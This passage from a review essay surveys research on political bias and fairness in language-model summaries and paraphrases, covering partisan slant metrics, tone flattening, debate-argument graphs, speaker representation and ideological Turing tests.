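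Earlier work had suggested that models lean towards the Democrats even when nobody asks them to. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, collected 20,344 articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. They had four models write three summaries of each article: one with no political instruction, one that favoured the Democrats and one that favoured the Republicans. They then trained one classifier to tell the default summaries from the pro-Democratic ones and another to tell them from the pro-Republican ones. Their polarization index is

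P = accuracy against pro-Democratic summaries − accuracy against pro-Republican summaries

If the classifiers scored 60% and 63%, P would be −3 percentage points. The default summaries would count as leaning pro-Democratic because they would be harder to tell apart from the pro-Democratic ones. P averaged −2.8 points. On guns, it ranged from +1.3 for Vicuna-7B to −9.5 for PaLM-2.

The index leaves out the original article, so it can't show whether a summary changed anything. If the articles leaned left, faithful summaries would too. A model that wrote cruder propaganda for the Republicans than for the Democrats would get a negative score even if its default summaries were neutral. The models are now several generations old, so the study's main value is historical.

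Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models for neutral summaries of centrist outlets' reports on 1,018 events. They then compared each summary with a left-leaning and a right-leaning article about the same event, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Most summaries were about equally similar to both articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash was closer to the right than GPT-4o-mini was, but only by 0.005 on a scale where identical texts score 1, a difference no reader would notice. The measure probably responds more to subject matter than to tone, so it might also miss differences that readers would notice. Because the researchers did not score the centrist reports the same way, we can't tell whether the models moved away from them.

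The worst results come from *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026), in which nine models summarised 1,000 articles that had left, centre or right labels from AllSides, a website that rates American news. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the summaries. When the models were told to be faithful, the summary's label matched the article's only 38% to 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of the mismatched summaries were labelled centrist.

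Errors by the grader may account for most of this apparently serious failure of summarisation. In another part of the study, Gemini 3 Pro labelled 12,000 full articles, and its agreement with AllSides works out at about 47%. Even if the models had copied the articles word for word, the grader would have agreed with the original labels only about half the time. The summaries did a little worse than that, so they may have lost some slant, though far less than the headline figure suggests. All the commercial models also tended to rate articles as centrist, so a grader chosen from among them is likely to rate summaries as centrist whatever their slant. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on a single grader.

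The same grader did recognise deliberate slant. It labelled Grok 4's left-leaning summaries "left" 95% of the time and its right-leaning ones "right" 83% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 85% and 61%. These models can evidently write with a slant, so their neutral tone is a default that probably comes from training.

### Is a calm summary of an angry text fair?

Suppose Martin writes in a newspaper column, "My mother lay in a hospital corridor for nineteen hours. Anyone who would cap immigration now should have to sit with her." A summary reads, "Martin favours more immigration until the hospitals have filled their vacancies." The summary includes his policy and the condition he attaches to it but leaves out his anger.

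There is a good case for the calm version. It lets readers judge the policy without feeling pushed, and it spares Joan, whom the column attacks, a hostile portrait. The browser study cites evidence that partisan news increases hostility between parties and that negative reporting drives many people away from news. If a calmer summary keeps those people reading, they may learn something about Martin's view they would otherwise miss.

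But Martin's anger also shows the reader how much the issue matters to him and what experience lies behind his view. The same researchers point out that emotional language conveys urgency, and that an open slant can help readers see where a journalist stands. A calm summary of a one-sided column may read as if the writer had weighed both sides. It may even make Martin look better than his column did, since his remark about people like Joan would have put some readers off. Calm summaries make other authors look worse, particularly those whose best argument is what happened to them.

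Much of this conflict disappears if we separate the summariser's tone from the author's. A summariser doesn't have to be angry to report anger: "Martin, whose mother waited nineteen hours in a hospital corridor, is furious with people who would cap immigration, and wants more of it until the hospitals have filled their vacancies." This reports Martin's anger faithfully without being angry at Joan. Flattening the tone makes a summary less faithful when the reader can no longer tell how the author felt. It usually makes the summary fairer when it removes only the summariser's own loaded words, or a reporter's slant in a story about other people.

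Existing measures don't separate anger in the summariser's own wording from anger the summary attributes to someone else. GPT-5.2 was asked how much anger a report "expressed", without being told whether to count attributed anger. It would be better to ask separately whether the summariser's own wording is loaded and whether a reader could tell what the author felt and about what. The first answer should be no for every summary, and the second should be yes whenever the author's feelings were part of what they were saying.

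### When models retell each other's texts

A reader may also see a summary of a summary, for example when one model condenses a report and another rewrites it for a newsletter. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested an extreme version by passing texts through chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous message and an instruction to share its important parts with the next AI agent. A final call rewrote the result for a human reader. They ran every chain 100 times and used a language model to rate tone.

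In one experiment, ten texts made the same claims about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of certainty, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". The originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2 out of 10 for assertiveness, but their summaries all scored near 4.4. Summarizing made cautious authors sound more certain than they were and dogmatic authors sound reasonable.

Another experiment followed five social media posts about leaving a job, each written to express a different emotion:

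| Original emotion | Still the main emotion after 100 retellings | Still the main emotion in the version for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anger remained almost unchanged after 100 retellings, but an instruction to address a human reader then turned 37% of the angry posts into hopeful ones. Of the five emotions, disgust is the most closely tied to morality, and it almost disappeared within ten retellings, mostly becoming hope or anxiety. Many moral positions rest on a sense that something is disgusting or degrading, so this result would be worrying if it held for political texts. But the original posts were about changing jobs, and there was only one for each emotion.

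The output was also less balanced, keeping an average of 0.9 of the three perspectives in a text on data privacy. When four arguments about a policy appeared in the same text, 25% of the key ideas in the stronger arguments survived, compared with 14% in the weaker ones, while arguments for and against the policy survived about equally well. When each argument appeared alone, the advantage of the stronger ones mostly disappeared. The model seems to have dropped weaker arguments in favor of stronger ones, whichever side they were on.

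In a news article with 26 marked details, hedges and quotations had half-lives of only one to three retellings. Few texts go through 100 models, but even a summary of a summary might lose a "perhaps". The instruction to pass on the important parts does invite some loss. Readers may not notice what is missing. In surveys of about 200 people for each type of text, participants found the retold versions more credible and polished than the originals, although they remembered fewer facts from them.

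### When the user wants one side

A lawyer preparing a defence has good reason to ask for a slanted summary. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. They asked for summaries from the viewpoint of a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one of the parties, and for a summary with no assigned role. In the prompt for defence lawyers, they asked for arguments that would support the client and replies to likely objections.

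The summaries for defence lawyers included fewer of the court's facts than those for judges or with no role specified, even though they had room for more. o1's defence summaries averaged 670 words, compared with 337 for its summaries with no role, and the extra words were presumably argument.

To measure slant, the researchers had models list the facts in each decision, mark each one as favourable or unfavourable to the defence, and check whether the summary included it. The score is

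favourability = share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included

A summary with 60% of the favourable facts and 50% of the unfavourable ones would score 0.10. In criminal cases, summaries written for the defence averaged 0.012 when one model evaluated them and 0.041 when another did. Summaries written without an assigned role averaged 0.047 and 0.048, so on this measure they favoured the defence slightly more than the defence summaries did.

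Three annotators with Swiss legal training reached a different result. In the five criminal cases they read, they judged all of o1's defence summaries, but fewer than a fifth of its prosecution summaries, favourable to the defence. The sample is tiny and the annotators agreed with each other only moderately, but the gap is too wide to ignore. The most likely explanation is that the slant lay more in how the summaries argued from the facts than in which facts they included. A checker that only counted facts for and against the defendant would have passed summaries that the annotators found one-sided.

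## Does a summary of a debate keep each side's arguments?

Suppose Martin makes three arguments in a debate, and a summary includes only the one about canteen food. The summary can pass a sentence-by-sentence check because he did make that argument. To notice that the other two are missing, a checker has to list his arguments and look for each one in the summary. A parliamentary debate may contain hundreds of arguments from dozens of people, so researchers have tried to automate the listing.

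### Listing the arguments

Argument mining is the automatic extraction of arguments from text. *ArgBench* (2026) describes the usual sequence. A program marks the passages that form part of an argument and labels each one, for instance as a claim or a premise. It then identifies which passages are connected and whether one supports or attacks the other. For example, "The wards are short of staff" supports Martin's proposal, and "There are too few homes" attacks it. The program does not extract premises that nobody stated.

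*ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) uses a list of this kind to score summaries. It splits each important argument in the source into small facts, and a model labels each fact as covered, missing or misstated in the summary. An argument's score is the share of its facts that the summary covers correctly, and the summary's score is the average over the arguments. Elaraby and Litman tested eight open models on long legal opinions, in which less than 8% of the text carries the argument. The best models scored about 0.7, compared with 0.98 for summaries written by people. All eight models were small and are now old, so current models may well do better.

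Such a list treats an argument that one person made and an argument that sixty people made alike. Key point analysis adds the numbers. Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020), in *From Arguments to Key Points*, collected about 7,000 short arguments that members of the public had written on 28 topics. A professional debater, who had not seen them, wrote up to seven key points for each side, and annotators matched the arguments to the points. The key points covered 72.5% of the arguments. These are the counts for a ban on homeschooling:

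| Side | Key point | Matching arguments |
|---|---|---|
| For a ban | Children need school to develop social skills | 61 |
| For a ban | Parents are not qualified to teach | 20 |
| For a ban | Nobody can regulate homeschooling | 15 |
| For a ban | Schools give a better education | 9 |
| Against a ban | Parents should be free to choose | 28 |
| Against a ban | It suits children who are ill, disabled, exceptional or religious | 25 |
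| Against a ban | Teaching can follow the child's pace | 21 |
| Against a ban | Schools have violence and bullying | 21 |
| Against a ban | Home is a good place to learn | 13 |
| Against a ban | Parents can give the child more attention | 7 |

Suppose a summary reported only that opponents of a ban want parents to give their children more attention. That point accounts for just 7 of that side's 115 matches. The low count is a reason to suspect a weak man but doesn't prove it, because a rare argument can still be strong.

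The lists can be poor. In *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, Shi and Cocarascu (2026) had annotators re-examine part of a standard collection that grew out of this work. The annotators judged that only 68% of the arguments filed under a key point expressed its reasoning, compared with 86% when a language model filed them. They also thought that nearly half the key points repeated others. A system that produced a better list than the official one would therefore lose marks for differing from it.

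People can disagree about whether one key point repeats another. In one example, an annotator reduced five key points for compulsory childhood vaccination to two, merging "necessary to protect others" into "saves lives". Someone who thinks the state may force people to protect others but not themselves would see these as different arguments, and would think only the first justifies compulsion.

### Turning a debate into a graph

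Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, compare the balance of argument in a debate with the balance in its summary. Members of the European Parliament debate resolutions made up of numbered provisions. Each provision and each argument from the speeches becomes a node in a graph. Claude Haiku 4.5 supplies the links by labelling pairs of sentences as support, attack or neither. The researchers build a second graph from the summary, with the same provisions, so that they can compare the two graphs provision by provision.

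Each provision starts with a strength of 0.5, halfway between rejection and acceptance. Each spoken argument starts at 0.2. Two arguments on the same side, with strengths a and b, combine to

a + b − ab

and further arguments join in the same way. Let v be a node's starting score, S the combined strength of its supporters and A that of its attackers. Then

strength = v + (1 − v)(S − A) if S is greater than A, and v − v(A − S) otherwise.

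Suppose a parliament debates Martin's proposal as a single provision. One member says that the wards are short of staff. Another says there are too few homes, and a third backs this up by saying that families are already sharing flats. A fourth says the schools are full. The argument about homes has a supporter, so its strength rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. Together with the argument about schools, the attack comes to 0.36 + 0.2 − 0.072 = 0.488. The support is 0.2, so the proposal ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.288 = 0.356, which means net opposition. Here is how three summaries would do:

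| | Arguments kept | Share in favour | Strength | Same side of 0.5 as the debate? | Within 0.1 of the debate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | All four | 1 in 4 | 0.356 | | |
| Summary A | Staff, homes, shared flats | 1 in 3 | 0.42 | Yes | Yes |
| Summary B | Staff, homes | 1 in 2 | 0.50 | No | No |
| Summary C | Staff | 1 in 1 | 0.60 | No | No |

Summary B gives each side one argument, and many readers would call it fair, but it makes an unpopular proposal look evenly contested.

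These columns include three of the paper's five metrics. The share in favour is the pro-con ratio, and the last two columns are balance-consistency and ε-accuracy, which the paper reports as shares of all the provisions in a debate. Another metric, relevance, is the share of arguments connected to any provision. The fifth checks whether a provision belongs to a set of arguments that can defend itself against every attack. Every summary scored perfectly on it, but only because no provision in any of the graphs belonged to such a set.

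The researchers published results for two debates, each summarised by Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku:

| | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning to the debate (BERTScore) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Sentence-by-sentence entailment | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Provisions on the same side of 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
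| Provisions within 0.1 of the debate | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The usual measures barely distinguish the summaries. In the first debate, Haiku's summary scores higher on entailment even though it is less balanced. One provision in the second debate called for the EU's programme of better regulation to continue. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Sonnet's summary kept six attacks on the provision, and Haiku's kept one.

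The balance figures probably overstate the distortion, though. Many provisions were close to 0.5 in the original debate, so a small change could move them across it. Sonnet's move from 0.47 to 0.54 counts as a reversal, while another provision that rose from 0.60 to 0.90 counts as preserved.

The formula also exaggerates the effect of shortening a debate. If 30 arguments support a provision and 10 attack it, both totals are close to their maximum of 1 and the strength is only 0.55. A summary with six supporting and two attacking arguments would keep the same proportions, but its strength would be 0.69, so it would fail the 0.1 test.

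The two graphs also follow different rules. In the debate, a speech can support or attack only earlier speeches, but in a summary any two sentences can support each other. This probably explains part of Haiku's 0.89. It had three supporters and one attacker, which at their starting scores would give 0.64, so other sentences must have strengthened the supporters. Some of the labels are also doubtful. For example, the statement that isolation was not an option and that the EU must ensure economic growth counted as support for better regulation. In a separate test, Haiku's labels were right 68% of the time, on a task where human annotators agreed with each other 77% of the time.

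More importantly, the method doesn't yet match individual arguments in the summary to those in the debate. If Summary A replaced the shortage of homes with a complaint about canteen queues, its scores would stay the same. The graph can therefore show when a summary drops most of one side's case, but not when it keeps the right number of arguments and picks the weakest ones. Cunningham and colleagues plan to add this matching, which would let them count omitted and invented arguments.

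### Which speakers disappear

Three of the same researchers had earlier measured how well summaries represent each speaker, in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025). They gave a model only the summary and a speaker's name, and had it reconstruct what that person had said. They define fidelity as the BERTScore between the reconstruction and the original speech. BERTScore uses embeddings to match words with similar meanings and runs from about 0 to 1. If the summary leaves the speaker out, there is nothing to reconstruct, so fidelity is zero.

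They illustrate the need for this with three people discussing an office budget. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste, and Ringo would rather have pastries. Comparing whole texts gave a score of 0.72 to a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions, and only 0.62 to a faithful rewording. Comparing speaker by speaker lowered the swap to 0.50 and the rewording to 0.56, while a summary that stayed close to the original words scored 0.77. The rewording now correctly scores above the swap, but the measure still penalises a good paraphrase almost as heavily as a reversal.

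The main study used 1,242 speeches from 50 debates held in 2005 and 2006, during the last parliamentary term for which official English translations exist. Five models wrote 2,000 summaries. The researchers then fitted a curve to the effect of speaking order:

logit(F) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

F is fidelity, logit(F) is the natural logarithm of F/(1 − F), and x runs from 0 for the first speaker to 1 for the last. For a speaker in the middle of a debate summarised by Claude Sonnet 4, x is 0.5, and the published coefficients give −0.174 − 4.410 × 0.5 + 3.311 × 0.25 = −1.551, which is a fidelity of 0.17. The same calculation gives the rest of this table. In the ordinary method, the model reads the whole debate and summarises it at once. In the two-level method, it first summarises each speech under headings such as position, argument and proposal. It then merges the summaries under each heading and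 writes the final summary from those.

| Model | Ordinary: first speaker | Middle | Last | Two-level: first speaker | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

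With the ordinary method, every model except GPT-5 poorly represented people who spoke in the middle of the debate. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 left many of them out. The two-level method made representation more even for all five models, but partly by representing some speakers less well. With Haiku, the first speakers lost 0.09 while the middle speakers gained 0.03. Sonnet's result is better because its middle and last speakers both gained noticeably.

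Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on the speaking-order bias. For GPT-5, the coefficients imply that the instruction lowered fidelity to a speaker in the middle of the debate from 0.42 to 0.28. Perhaps the model mentioned every speaker too briefly to convey anyone's argument.

The summaries also represented speakers of languages other than English less well, especially with the Claude models, and the two-level method mostly didn't help. This effect was smaller than that of speaking order. It appeared even when the model summarised the official English translation, so the model's grasp of the language can't fully explain it. The researchers suspect that some content was lost in the official translations, many of which passed through a third language. They also acknowledge that the embeddings behind their measure work less well for languages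 with little text online. A good summary of a Maltese or Estonian speech might score low for that reason alone.

Claude's summaries had higher fidelity scores for left-of-centre parties than for others. Phi-4's summaries showed the same gap only after the two-level method led the model to leave out fewer speakers. Splitting the score into precision (how much of what the summary attributes to a speaker is supported by the speech) and recall (how much of the speech the summary includes) showed that the advantage was in recall. The summaries included more of what left-of-centre members had said, but showed no clear sign of misrepresenting the others. The regression controlled for speaking order but not for speech length or subject, so differences in how the parties speak could account for part of the gap.

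### Left, right and centre

Parliamentary speeches are labelled with a name and a party, but a model summarizing a mix of opinion columns has to work out which arguments belong to which side. Deas and McKeown (2024), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, built a test of this called PoliSum from 907 issues of The Flip Side, a newsletter that quotes American commentators from both sides. A model receives about ten passages in alternating order and has to write one sentence on what the left thinks and another on what the right thinks.

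Six political science students rated summaries by three of the eleven models tested. GPT-4o's summaries scored highest, beating the newsletter's own on all five qualities: the direction of the stance, its object, its intensity, the amount of agreement within the side, and the reasoning. The newsletter's sentences were half as long, which left less room for reasoning. All the models drew more on the first passages than on later ones. They also tended to take a specific argument from one or two columns and present it as the view of the left or the right. For example, the newsletter summarized the right's position on Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the Supreme Court as "The right applauds Barrett's confirmation." All three models instead gave the argument that Republicans had broken no norms, which is narrower and may have come from only a few of the columnists.

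The automatic scores were almost useless for judging individual summaries, since their correlations with the students' ratings ranged from −0.10 to 0.09. One standard faithfulness score gave 0.8 out of 100 to a summary of the left's view of Attorney General William Barr and 94.4 to the matching summary of the right's, although Deas and McKeown found no noticeable errors in either. Across the dataset, that score and another like it tended to be higher for summaries of the right, while two measures of similarity to the reference were higher for summaries of the left, so a researcher could find a political bias in either direction depending on the measure used.

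*When Bigger Isn't Better* found that few summaries of balanced sets of news articles came out as centrist. The right's share of the output ranged from 38% to 66%, and was larger than the left's or the centre's for 10 of the 13 open models. Larger models were not reliably fairer. None of the four prompts that asked for fairness in different ways helped every model, and the summaries also named fewer of the people and organisations in the articles.

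But the researchers took each article's leaning from its publisher's rating and each summary's leaning from a classifier. If the classifier seldom labels anything centrist, even accurate summaries of centrist articles will seem to lean left or right. Scoring the articles with the same classifier would have tested for this. Kennedy and colleagues used a different grader and found the opposite, a drift towards the centre. The results may differ more because of the graders than because of the summaries.

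### Should both sides get equal space?

The sides of a debate seldom make equal numbers of arguments. If nineteen members speak for a provision and one speaks against it, a summary that gives each side a paragraph misrepresents how the speakers were divided. *When Bigger Isn't Better* measures equal and proportional representation separately. Equal Fairness measures the gap between the best and worst represented political leanings, while Ratio Fairness measures how far the summary's proportions depart from those of the sources. If the sources are two left-wing articles, one centrist and one right-wing, a summary that is half left-wing, a quarter centrist and a quarter right-wing is perfect under Ratio Fairness but unequal under Equal Fairness.

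For a source-bound summary, the objection is right. The task is to report what people said, and the numbers are part of that. But strict proportion has its own faults. A side with 5% of the arguments would get half a sentence in a ten-sentence summary, which in practice means nothing. The number of speeches may also depend on how many seats a party has, or on how well a campaign organised its supporters, and neither makes an argument more worth hearing. (How good the evidence is for each side is a different matter again.)

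In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 18 models summarised sets of opinions that 3,000 Americans had written on ten public questions, and the summaries systematically represented minority views less well than majority views. The scores came from a specially trained model whose ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48, though the best general-purpose model in that comparison reached about 0.20.

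Equal coverage, where a summary includes the same share of what each side said, might be a better target than equal space. In the homeschooling counts, a summary that gave each side's top two points would cover 81 of the 105 matches in favour of a ban (77%) but only 53 of the 115 against it (46%), because the opponents' reasons were more varied. Including the opponents' top four points would raise their coverage to 95 matches (83%). That summary is fairer because it has twice as many points against the ban as for it. It can use phrases such as "most supporters of a ban said" or "a few opponents said" to convey the numbers, so the length it gives each view doesn't have to match them.

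Someone still has to decide which arguments count as the same. Grouping the opponents' points about pace, special needs and attention as "it suits some children better" would make their case look less varied and reduce the space it deserved.

The open task has no transcript whose arguments can be counted, and a model may draw on a narrow range of arguments. *Argument Collapse* compared essays by human writers and models on 195 debates in the New York Times. It found that 65% of the human writers' main arguments appeared only once in a debate, compared with 3% of the models'. The essays weren't summaries of opinion, but a model that repeats the same few arguments in essays would probably also leave out less common ones when asked what each side thinks.

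## Would the people who hold a position recognise it?

When a model describes a position without a source text, the people who hold that position are the natural judges of the description. In an ideological Turing test, they read an outsider's account of their view without knowing that an outsider wrote it.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in 2011 to check a claim by another economist, Paul Krugman, that liberals could explain how conservatives think but conservatives couldn't do the same for liberals. Caplan adapted Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. A liberal who can pose as a conservative without conservatives noticing probably understands them well. Under Rapoport's rule, people know that a critic is restating their position and may approve out of politeness. Caplan's test prevents this by not telling the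 judges who is a critic.

### Agreeing with a text and spotting an impostor

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, turned Caplan's idea into an experiment on British disputes over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. They recruited 600 writers, 100 from each side of each dispute. Each writer gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that someone on the other side might. Another 1,200 people, 200 from each side of each dispute, then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written them.

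An imitation passed if supporters of the position rated it at least as high as the average rating they gave genuine supporters' reasons, rounded to the nearest point on the scale. The researchers also tried a fixed pass mark, which required "agree" or "strongly agree". All ratings in this table come from people who hold the position in the first column.

| Position | Who imitated it | Average for genuine reasons | Average for imitations | Passed the relative mark | Passed the fixed mark |
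|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For veganism | Non-vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Against veganism | Vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% | 32% |
| For the vaccines | Opponents | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Against the vaccines | Supporters | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% | 49% |
| For Brexit | Remainers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% | 44% |
| Against Brexit | Leavers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% | 46% |

The imitations did well, scoring less than a point below the genuine reasons in every row. The pass rates are harder to interpret. Non-vegans gave their own side's reasons an average of 4.49, which rounds to 4, "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan could pass by writing a reason that left non-vegans indifferent. (By the same rounding, 5.57 becomes 6, "agree", so the two rates for the case against vaccines should be equal, but the paper reports 54% and 49%.) Many genuine reasons would also fail a pass mark set near their own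 average, so a pass rate of 54% doesn't mean that the other 46% misrepresented anyone. Brand and colleagues leave open whether their figures show a surprising success or a surprising failure.

A more basic problem is that people can agree with a reason that isn't their own. Non-vegans rated the arguments for veganism at 4.55, slightly higher than the arguments for their own side. By this measure, an account of the opposite view would have passed as theirs.

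The researchers also removed mockery and put every reason in the first person before anyone rated it. One writer had called vaccine refusers idiots who expect to become magnetic, but the raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me". This stopped tone from revealing who the impostors were. A test of paraphrases should keep the original tone, because loaded wording is one of the faults it has to detect.

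Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a study by Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols that is closer to Caplan's original idea. In 2019 they asked 902 American Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". Half had to pretend to belong to the other party, and all writers could earn a bonus by convincing most of their readers. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and were paid for correctly guessing which were real.

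The readers did no better than chance at telling real statements from pretended ones, even with statements from their own party. They called too many statements real, and they were no more accurate when they felt confident. Writers with stronger party loyalty were no better or worse at pretending.

This is good evidence that partisans can write a plausible paragraph for the other side, but weaker evidence that they understand it. A statistical model sorted the same statements correctly about 70% of the time, so the fakes differed from the real ones in ways that readers missed. Writing a hundred words about a party also takes little knowledge, and the readers, unlike Turing's judges, couldn't ask questions. Mastroianni points to a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the American health insurance law, so the result may not hold for narrower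 topics.

Neither criterion suits a paraphrase well. Joan's allies would all agree that "the country needs more homes", but so might Martin, and the sentence omits what Joan's allies want done about immigration. They might also believe that somebody on their side made a crude remark about foreigners, and still reject it as an account of their view. When a model wrote the text, judges using the detection criterion may also notice the machine's style and fail an accurate account. It would be better to ask people who hold the position whether the account states it at the right strength and for their own reasons, and what it leaves out.

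### How models play a partisan

Most research has compared models' accounts of a position with data about the people who hold it, without asking those people to judge the accounts. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used a long-running survey of American voters, who placed themselves on scales for issues such as health insurance, where 1 meant a government plan and 7 meant private insurance. The researchers asked six models and some of the respondents to place the two parties on the same scales.

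Let r be the average answer of Republican voters and d the average answer of Democratic voters. The researchers described the estimate of the Republican position as

estimate = r + γ(r − d)

The value γ measures how much an estimate exaggerates the gap between the parties, and an accurate estimate has γ = 0. People had an average γ of 0.44, and every model exaggerated more, including GPT-4 at 0.89 and Gemini at 1.66. If Republicans averaged 4.5 and Democrats 3.5, the estimated Republican average would be about 4.9 from people, 5.4 from GPT-4 and 6.2 from Gemini.

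Part of this may come from a difference in the questions rather than from error. The survey asked voters about themselves, while the models had to place "the Republican Party", whose leaders and platform may be further from the centre than its average voter. The comparison with people is fairer because they answered the same question as the models. Even so, γ varied widely between issues, and all six models are now old.

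Jeoung and colleagues also tried warning the models about stereotypes. The warning cut GPT-4's score on a separate measure of stereotyping from 115 to 27, barely changed Qwen2.5's, and raised the small Llama 3's from 11 to 17. The survey answers themselves scored 18, so a lower score isn't always more accurate.

A newer model shows signs of a similar problem. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compares how real and simulated partisans changed their beliefs about people who disagree with them. On whether those people "believe untrue things", real Democrats and Republicans became less hostile by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while GPT-5.1's simulated Democrats became 0.4 points more hostile and its simulated Republicans 1.2 points more hostile. Both real and simulated partisans became less hostile on whether opponents were "not thinking clearly", but the simulated ones changed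 much less.

Giving a model more information about a person can make its caricature of them worse. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, had six models impersonate 1,186 real users of X (formerly Twitter) who had discussed the 2024 American presidential election. Each model replied to a post that the real user had also answered. In one condition the model received only the user's political leaning, and in the other it received the user's profile and 30 of their posts.

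When given the posts, DeepSeek wrote replies for Republican users that matched their leaning 95% of the time, up from about 45% without them. But for users with no clear leaning, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. DeepSeek also used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as the real users did, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 or 15 times as often. Nudo and colleagues report that models caricatured both left-leaning and right-leaning users, but right-leaning users more. The difference in hashtags was slight, so the imbalance is less certain than the exaggeration.

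These results are consistent with the finding by Röttger and colleagues that models distort people less when they have a full paragraph to rewrite. A model rewriting a paragraph has a particular claim to preserve, while one that has to say something new in a person's voice, here in under 100 characters, will probably rely on whatever makes that voice distinctive.

### Model comments beside real ones

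American federal agencies must let the public comment on regulations they propose. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments and used some of them to test models on 558 proposals. The models read a proposal and generated claims about how it should change. Another model then compared these with 43,371 claims from real commenters.

Two measures are needed for such a comparison, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues:

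coverage = views that both the holders and the model give / all views that the holders give

validity = views that both the holders and the model give / all views that the model gives

A model can raise its coverage by listing every argument it can think of, including some that nobody holds. Validity exposes those inventions, which are the hollow men of the open task. DOCKET reports both measures, under the names recall and precision. These are the results for GPT-5:

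| How the model worked | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.8% | 18.1% |
| Seven personas, such as a labour union or an industry group, with the answers pooled | 60.4% | 20.3% |
| Extra facts retrieved from real comments on other proposals | 28.6% | 24.7% |

Validity was mostly between 18% and 30% across all the models and methods. The invalid claims weren't necessarily foolish. More than half of all the models' claims made a new point on a topic that commenters had raised. The plain request asked for the model's own criticism, not an account of what others thought, so a new point was a legitimate answer. People make original points too, so the figures would be easier to judge beside the validity of one commenter's claims measured against everyone else's.

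The personas are a better test of how well a model can represent what a group thinks, and the models did poorly. The gain in coverage came mostly from the models writing several times as many claims. When a model was asked to write as a labour union, its stance changed but its arguments were still about procedure and cost. About three quarters of the unions' claims in this comparison were about safety, but only 6% of the models' claims were. For the GPT models, the persona raised agreement with real union comments by at most a few percentage points.

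Without personas, most models' output agreed most often with government or industry commenters and least often with unions. Llama 3.3 70B's output, for example, was on the same side as government commenters in 47% of the cases where both addressed the same point, and as unions in 26%. Human commenters also agreed with unions less often than with other groups, but the gap was smaller.

The models were also much milder than the public. They opposed a proposal outright in 5% of their claims, compared with 30% for people. GPT-5-mini argued from procedure in 60% of its claims, compared with 16% for people, and from personal experience in fewer than 1%, compared with 6% for people. The models almost never made arguments like that of a nurse who writes that a rule would have harmed one of her patients.

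Models exaggerated the views of partisans on X but toned down those of the public in a regulatory proceeding. Spangher and colleagues suspect that the legal language of a proposed rule leads a model to write like the lawyers and officials who usually produce such documents. The exaggeration on X could have a similar cause, since slogans are part of the style there. If so, the same question about Joan's side might get a fiercer answer in a chat about social media than in a policy memo, and a tester should ask it in several settings.

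Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lacked information about the groups more than they lacked instructions. Retrieved facts raised validity more than personas did, which supports this conclusion. But the facts also lowered coverage, perhaps because the model built its comment around the few it was given.

### Asking holders about a model's answer

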